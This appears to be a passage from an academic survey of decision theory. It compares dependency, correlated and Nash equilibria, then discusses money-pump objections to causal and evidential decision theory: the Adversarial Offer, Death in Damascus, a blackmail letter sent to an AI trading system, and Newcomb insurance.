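Which outcomes count as equilibria can depend on how the limit is defined. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, allow sequences that include negative and complex numbers, which suits their algebraic methods. Outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects then count as equilibria, but they don't under Spohn's definition, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

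Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, also allows dependence. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. For Ann, the condition is

Σ P(B = b | A = a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(B = b | A = a) × u(a′, b).

The only difference from Spohn's condition is that a replaces a′ in the probability on the right. When Ann considers disobeying, she keeps the beliefs about Bob that her instruction gave her. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes the same contrast, and points out that the usual notion of a best response ignores the evidence a deviation would provide. (Spohn's printed formula for correlated equilibrium uses Bob's overall probabilities on the right, but it also excludes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.)

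A signal can still be valuable in other games. In Spohn's example of hawk and dove, two doves get 6 each, a hawk gets 7 against a dove, who gets 2, and two hawks get nothing. The mediator tells both to be doves half the time, and otherwise picks one at random to be the hawk. Obeying pays 5.25 on average. The table gives the highest payoff that both players can receive equally under each kind of equilibrium:

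| Equilibrium | How Ann judges a deviation | Hawk and dove | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Bob's probabilities stay fixed | 4.67 | 1 |
| Correlated | Bob's probabilities given her instruction stay fixed | 5.25 | 1 |
| Dependency | Bob's probabilities change with her action | 6 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, no signal can make cooperation a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

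Dependency equilibria include cooperation partly because the definition admits so many outcomes. Joint defection also qualifies, as do many mixtures. If both players cooperate half the time and choose the same action with probability 5/7, each action has an expected payoff of 15/7, so neither player has a reason to change. Spohn cites a game by Selten and Leopold in which Newcomb's predictor is a player who wants to be right. Its dependency equilibria include one-boxing with a correct forecast and two-boxing with a wrong one. The predictor can have no reason to change the wrong forecast if they believe that the agent would have one-boxed had they forecast two-boxing.

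The definition therefore doesn't tell Ann which conditional probabilities to have. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a "self-confirming linking" between two agents, a restriction on their joint decisions that holds if both believe it. If both believe that they will decide alike, they cooperate, and their decisions match. If both reason as though their decisions were independent, they defect, and nothing happens to prove them wrong. Spohn selects joint cooperation because no other dependency equilibrium of the game is better for either player, but Ann still needs a reason to believe that Bob would defect if she did.

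### A loop or a common cause?

In a dependency equilibrium, Ann's and Bob's actions seem to depend on each other. If this dependence were causal, it would be a loop, and Spohn writes that he dismissed the idea for that reason when he first had it in 1982.

Spohn's later defence is that the loop may appear only because a coarse graph, which contains just the two actions, leaves out their common causes. His finer graph adds each player's decision situation, as his reflexive graph for Newcomb's problem does. It has no arrow between the actions, but the two decision situations influence each other over time. Ann's decision situation is therefore a cause of her own action and, through its influence on Bob's decision situation, of Bob's action.

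This removes the loop but requires some influence between the decision situations, even though the prisoners are in separate cells. Spohn answers that only their actions have to be independent. He thinks the players should see their decision situations as entangled even without communication, because only then can each maximise conditional expected payoff. That gives them a reason to want the entanglement, but it doesn't show that the entanglement exists.

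A shared education or temperament would be a more ordinary link between strangers. But it would be a cause of both decision situations, as in Eells's graph for Newcomb's problem, and Spohn recommends two-boxing under that graph. His defence is therefore most convincing for players who could detect each other's commitments before they were separated. He admits to a "remaining uncertainty" about the prisoner's dilemma that he does not feel about Newcomb's problem.

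In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he meets his mirror-image double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird. Leslie doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causation". It is reciprocal, since the double equally quasi-causes Leslie's throw. It can also run backwards in time, as when a fast computer model of Leslie has already made the choice he is about to make. It comes in degrees, because replicas can be more or less accurate.

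On this view, Ann should cooperate with a good enough replica, and one-box if the predictor uses such a replica. Leslie compares the replica to an actor who watches your choice and tries to copy it, but fails 8% of the time. It would be foolish to defect on the grounds that defecting has the higher payoff whatever the actor does, and Leslie sees no relevant difference if a computer replica is equally reliable.

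CDT agrees about the actor because the actor's choice depends causally on yours, so the comparison assumes what two-boxers deny. Leslie's case is strongest when the symmetry is perfect, because the laws he describes would then be broken if only one of the doubles threw a stone. A replica that fails 8% of the time is not guaranteed to match. "Quasi-causation" then seems to be another name for statistical dependence, and it gives Ann no new reason to cooperate.

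### Strangers, voters and copies

Neal argues that the prisoner's dilemma resembles his impersonal problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last moment, each can replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Sue may be a passable replica of Alice, but she is just as good a replica of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type, so her choice is not a prediction about Alice in particular.

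Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because Alice doesn't know what share of people like them cooperate. Neal calculates the strength of this evidence by supposing that Alice's knowledge is equivalent to having seen 2n earlier cases, half of them cooperators. If she cooperates, her probability that Sue will too rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(2n + 1). With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating as long as she has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cases are enough for EDT to recommend defecting, as CDT does, because the probability of a match is then 2/3 and cooperating requires more than 5/7.

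If members of one population meet at random, those who cooperate earn less than those who defect. Cooperators can come out ahead only when we pool groups with different habits. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, whose members meet only each other, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group in which 90% cooperate | 2.70 | 4.60 |
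| Group in which 10% cooperate | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 1.72 |

EDT uses the bottom row if Ann doesn't know which group she is in. Neal thinks she should defect, because she can't choose her group and defectors do better in both. He suspects that any discomfort about this is moral and comes from forgetting that the players are supposed to care only about their own money.

Voting in a large election is even closer to the impersonal problem. Suppose that a proposal passes if more than half of those eligible vote for it, and that its supporters care only about their own interests. One vote has almost no chance of changing the result, so CDT recommends staying at home if voting takes any real time or effort. But if a supporter thinks they are typical, their decision to vote is evidence that more of the others will vote too, so EDT may recommend voting.

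Neal's second voting example makes EDT look worse. A voter who is both tolerant and conscientious supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. Conscientious people also decide whether to vote in a similar way, so this voter's decision is evidence about their turnout. If conscientious people favour the conservative by 60% to 40%, and voting would raise the voter's estimate of the group's turnout by one percentage point, the conservative's expected lead would grow by 0.2% of the group. Under EDT, this is a reason against voting for the liberal, although the vote itself can only help the liberal. A defender of EDT could reply that the voter's decision is better evidence about conscientious liberals than about conscientious people in general. That would weaken the example, but only by changing the correlations that Neal stipulates.

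Neal's analogy is persuasive for strangers, whose correlation would disappear if they knew the share of cooperators in their population, but it fits copies less well. Suppose Ann and Bob are deterministic copies with identical inputs, like Carlsmith's AI systems, and they know that exactly half of all programs cooperate. Ann can infer nothing about a randomly chosen program from her own choice, but she can still infer what Bob will do. Bob is therefore more like a predictor who simulates the agent than one who makes the same forecast for everybody. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating, while Lewis would still defect.

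Neal's argument for one-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent doesn't support cooperating here, because each copy wants the money for itself, and cooperating can only give the million to the other copy.

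## Can relying on one kind of dependence make an agent lose money?

Two-boxers answer the argument from riches by saying that the predictor offered them less. That answer is harder to give when an agent pays even though it could have walked away for free, and critics have designed problems in which CDT or EDT seems to recommend doing this. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues that although hardly anyone will meet Newcomb's predictor, people have a reason to set up a scheme that reliably takes money from followers of a theory.

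### An offer that always looks profitable

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that they predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties think the prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict. Let A be the purchase and F the forecast, each now equal to 1 for the first box, 2 for the second and 0 for neither. Each box then holds $3 unless F equals its number.

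Suppose the buyer is sure to buy something and is equally inclined to each box, and that the seller, when wrong, always names the other box. The joint distribution is then:

| | F = 1 ($3 in the second box) | F = 2 ($3 in the first box) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| A = 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A buyer of the first box finds money in it with probability 0.125/0.50 = 0.25, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. The same is true of the second box, so EDT recommends buying neither. CDT uses the unconditional probability that a box contains money, which is 0.5. Buying either box is then worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so CDT recommends buying one.

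CDT recommends a purchase whatever the buyer believes about the forecast. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities for the three forecasts.

1. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁.
2. These add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
3. At least one box therefore holds money with probability 0.5 or more, and CDT values it at $0.50 or more.

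Yet as soon as the buyer has paid, they agree with the seller that the box in their hands is probably empty.

The seller can also profit with an accuracy below 75%. At 55%, they could put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. CDT would still value buying one of the boxes at 5 cents or more, while buyers would lose about 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will make the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller promises to cancel the offer if the buyer pays $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outside observer, expects to lose $0.25 on average by doing so. Paying $0.20 is a smaller loss, so they pay. They could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch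 book.

An EDT follower who expected to switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's purchase. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice also changes once the predictor has examined the agent, but no comparable event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer could avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday the plan CDT would have favoured on Monday, which is to refuse both offers. But this doesn't help in the original version, where the buyer chooses only once.

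### Choices that undermine themselves

An agent's beliefs about the forecast change as they deliberate, and under CDT this can change which act looks best. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent may take one of three boxes, a red one, a green one or a third that always holds £100. If the predictor forecast red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If it forecast green, the red box holds £90 and the green £70. If it forecast the third box, the red and green boxes each hold £100.

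An agent who considers all three forecasts equally likely values the red box most, at about £103. But as they become sure of taking it, they also become sure that the predictor foresaw this, and the green box seems worth £10 more than the red. If they then lean towards green, red looks better again. With a near-perfect predictor, both boxes are worth £110 under CDT when the agent is two-thirds sure of taking red.

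The Adversarial Offer is unstable in the same way. A buyer who expects to take the first box with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 gives F = 1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Under CDT, the first box is then worth −$0.10 and the second $1.10, so the buyer has a reason to switch. Someone who is sure of buying neither box also has a reason to switch, because both boxes then probably hold money.

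Gibbard and Harper used an old story to illustrate this kind of instability. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, fleeing costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000. The more certain the man is of going to one city, the more CDT favours the other. Joyce recommends deliberating until neither option looks better, which happens when the man is 50.05% sure of staying.

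Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Letting the coin decide would give him a 50% chance of living. But in Joyce's balanced state, CDT assigns the same value, $499,500, to staying, fleeing and tossing the coin before the $1 price, so under CDT he should keep his dollar. He knows that without the coin he is certain to die. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably consider this a more serious failure than his inability to make up his mind.

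### Can the buyer deliberate or randomise?

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer acts on beliefs from before deliberation. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. Neither buying a box nor declining meets this condition, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer finds money at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. The buyer then has no reason to pay on Monday and does better than a follower of EDT.

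If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, being undecided between the boxes is worth −$0.25, although CDT still values each box at $0.50. Neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is better in that case, but can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here. Paying $0.20 on Monday would then be a sensible precaution for someone who expects to act foolishly on Tuesday.

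Tossing a coin would also protect the buyer from a seller who can't predict it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that orthodox CDT never requires a coin toss. It permits one only when the boxes look equally good, and a buyer could just as well break ties by alphabetical order. The seller could also empty both boxes on seeing a coin. Under CDT, buying by coin toss would then be worth about −$1, so the buyer wouldn't do it, and the original argument would apply again.

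Not every agent can be unpredictable. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can work out what it will buy. People are also predictable to some degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

They suggest a way to avoid the loss while still two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could consider several probability distributions at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each act by its worst case among them. Neither box would then be worth buying. Two-boxing would still be the better choice in Newcomb's problem, because it is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

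The loss counts against the buyer's decision rule, not the buyer's probabilities. The rule is to take whichever act looks best at the moment, even if choosing it will make it look bad. The buyer in the table is right to give money in the first box a probability of 0.5 before choosing, and 0.25 after choosing that box. Schwarz's version of CDT drops the rule but leaves a fully predictable buyer without clear advice. The test is also hard to call unfair, since declining is free. But the objection does not carry over directly to two-boxing, which is stable because becoming sure of two-boxing never makes one-boxing look better under CDT.

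### The blackmail letter

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a way to take money from agents that follow EDT. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the system $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there will be a scandal, and uses the system's source code to predict, perfectly, whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter only if there will be a scandal or the system would pay, but not both. In the letter, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

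The table gives the probability of each outcome for a system that would pay and for one that would refuse:

| | Scandal, letter | Scandal, no letter | No scandal, letter | No scandal, no letter | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0 | $100.2 million |
| Would refuse | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.996 | $0.6 million |

Once the letter has arrived, only the two "letter" columns matter. The probability of a scandal is then 0 if the system pays and 1 if it refuses. The expected loss is $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so EDT recommends paying.

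CDT uses the same probability of a scandal for both acts, so paying is always $100 million worse than refusing. If the system initially assigned equal probabilities to paying and refusing, the probability of a scandal is still 0.004 after the letter arrives. The expected loss is then $0.6 million for refusing and $100.6 million for paying.

The total probability of a scandal is 0.004 in each row of the table. Willingness to pay affects the cases in which the letter comes, but not whether there is a scandal. Willingness to pay and the scandal are statistically dependent only given that the letter has arrived, because the letter is an effect of both the scandal and the prediction. Fiona's lunch and dinner became dependent in the same way once she knew she had food poisoning.

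This is why the tickle defence, which relies on self-knowledge, fails here. Knowing its own disposition only helps the agent work out from the letter whether there is a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who retell the story with a termite infestation in place of the scandal, note that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and expects to pay. It refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero, which leaves EDT's value for that act undefined.

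Defenders of EDT can reply that an agent using EDT would commit to refusing if it could do so before any letter arrived, since the expected loss is $0.6 million from refusing and $100.2 million from paying. An agent could therefore use evidential reasoning to choose a policy in advance and then keep to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer list the blackmail letter among several cases in which EDT's advice changes over time, and they think a defender can explain such changes by pointing to what the agent learns in between. But an agent who follows EDT's advice after the letter arrives still pays $100 million and gains nothing by it.

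Another defence, like Neal's argument for one-boxing, applies only to predictors who simulate the agent. Suppose the researcher's prediction involves a conscious simulation of the system reading the letter. The reader may then be the simulation, which sees a letter whether or not there is a scandal. If the reader refuses, the probability of a scandal stays below 1%, so EDT recommends refusing, provided that the simulation cares about the real system's money.

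*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar objection without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is sure that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

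John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, this may be the second round with a rigged light, so red is weaker evidence of torture and the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore recommends paying to make the light less informative, even though paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these figures depend on a disputed view of how to reason when one's memory may have been erased, and that on a rival view paying is not evidence against torture.

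In both cases, the agent loses money while using correct conditional probabilities. If the system is going to pay, the letter does mean that there is no scandal. The agent's rule is at fault because it counts this news as a benefit of paying. The test does not seem unfair, since the researcher can profit only from a system that is willing to pay. But the objection is to EDT's reason for one-boxing, not to one-boxing itself. As Isaacs and Levinstein point out, functional decision theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in both of these cases.

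### Betting on the predictor

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance uses a pair of choices to challenge CDT. In Neal's presentation, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair when the predictor's accuracy is 0.75.

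Suppose that the accuracy is 0.8 and that the agent is equally likely to take one box or two. The joint distribution of choice and forecast then has 0.4 in each matching cell and 0.1 in each of the others. A and F have their usual meanings again, and the amounts are in dollars:

| Plan | Payoff if F = 1 | Payoff if F = 2 | EDT's value | CDT's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 | 85 | 25 |
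| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 | 15 | 75 |

If CDT compares whole plans, it never recommends betting "right". Any plan that includes that bet pays $50 less than making the opposite box choice and betting "wrong", whatever the forecast was.

But by the time the agent bets, it has already chosen its boxes, and under CDT it treats that choice as evidence like any other fact. The forecast is right with probability 0.8, so betting "right" has an expected value of $5 and betting "wrong" has one of −$5. An agent who applies CDT one step at a time therefore bets "right" and ends up with a pair of acts that is certain to pay $50 less than another pair.

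An EDT agent also one-boxes and bets "right", and Ahmed accepts that this plan is open to the same criticism. He aims to defend one-boxing against the complaint that the agent could certainly have done better. If that complaint is decisive against EDT in Newcomb's problem, it should be decisive against CDT here.

A CDT agent who foresees betting "right" takes one box if they initially think a one-box forecast more likely than not, and both boxes otherwise. Leaning towards either choice then makes that choice look better. An agent who instead picks the best combined plan for the boxes and the bet can't settle on one. If they lean towards two-boxing, they become more confident that the opaque box is empty, so it looks better to one-box and bet "wrong". If they lean towards one-boxing, it looks better to two-box and bet "wrong".

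Neal uses this instability to argue that nobody could create Newcomb insurance by realistic means. He imagines an agent with a button that switches a display between one box and two. A hidden timer makes the displayed choice final at some moment in the last ten minutes. The agent keeps pressing the button as their beliefs change, so the final choice is effectively random, with each option equally likely. A predictor who can't foresee it is right only half the time, but the problem requires an accuracy above 0.75. Predicting the button presses would take a detailed simulation of the whole person, since even a thought about dinner could affect their timing. Neal concludes that forbidding agents to randomise would amount to forbidding them to use CDT.

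If so, the test is unfair to agents who choose between whole plans, because it requires them to be predictable when their reasoning makes them unpredictable. The argument is weaker for agents who foresee their own bet, since their choice is stable. Neal doubts that first impressions should settle the matter, but does not pursue the point. The argument also doesn't cover deterministic programs, which someone with the source code could predict. For these agents, the $50 shortfall shows that CDT can reject a plan and still recommend each of its steps.

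Neal wonders whether the same argument would make the Adversarial Offer impossible, but does not try to prove it. A proof would be harder there because the seller needs an accuracy only slightly above one half, and a small regularity in how people waver could be enough to reach it.

If the predictor does simulate the agent, Neal argues that CDT gives sensible advice. The agent is again equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real person to get the money. Suppose they expect their other self to one-box and bet "right". Their own options are then worth the following:

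- One-boxing and betting "right" is worth $125 whether they are real or simulated.
- One-boxing and betting "wrong" is worth $75 if they are real and $125 if they are simulated, an average of $100.
- Two-boxing and betting "right" is worth $25 if they are real and −$75 if they are simulated, an average of −$25.
- Two-boxing and betting "wrong" is worth $175 if they are real and −$75 if they are simulated, an average of $50.

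One-boxing and betting "right" is the only plan that is a best response to itself. CDT therefore agrees with EDT, and the agent has no reason to change their mind when betting. The objection that another plan would certainly have paid $50 more no longer applies, because the agent's choice may determine the forecast. However, Neal doubts that any simulation could predict a wavering person this accurately, since the smallest error might reverse the simulated choice.
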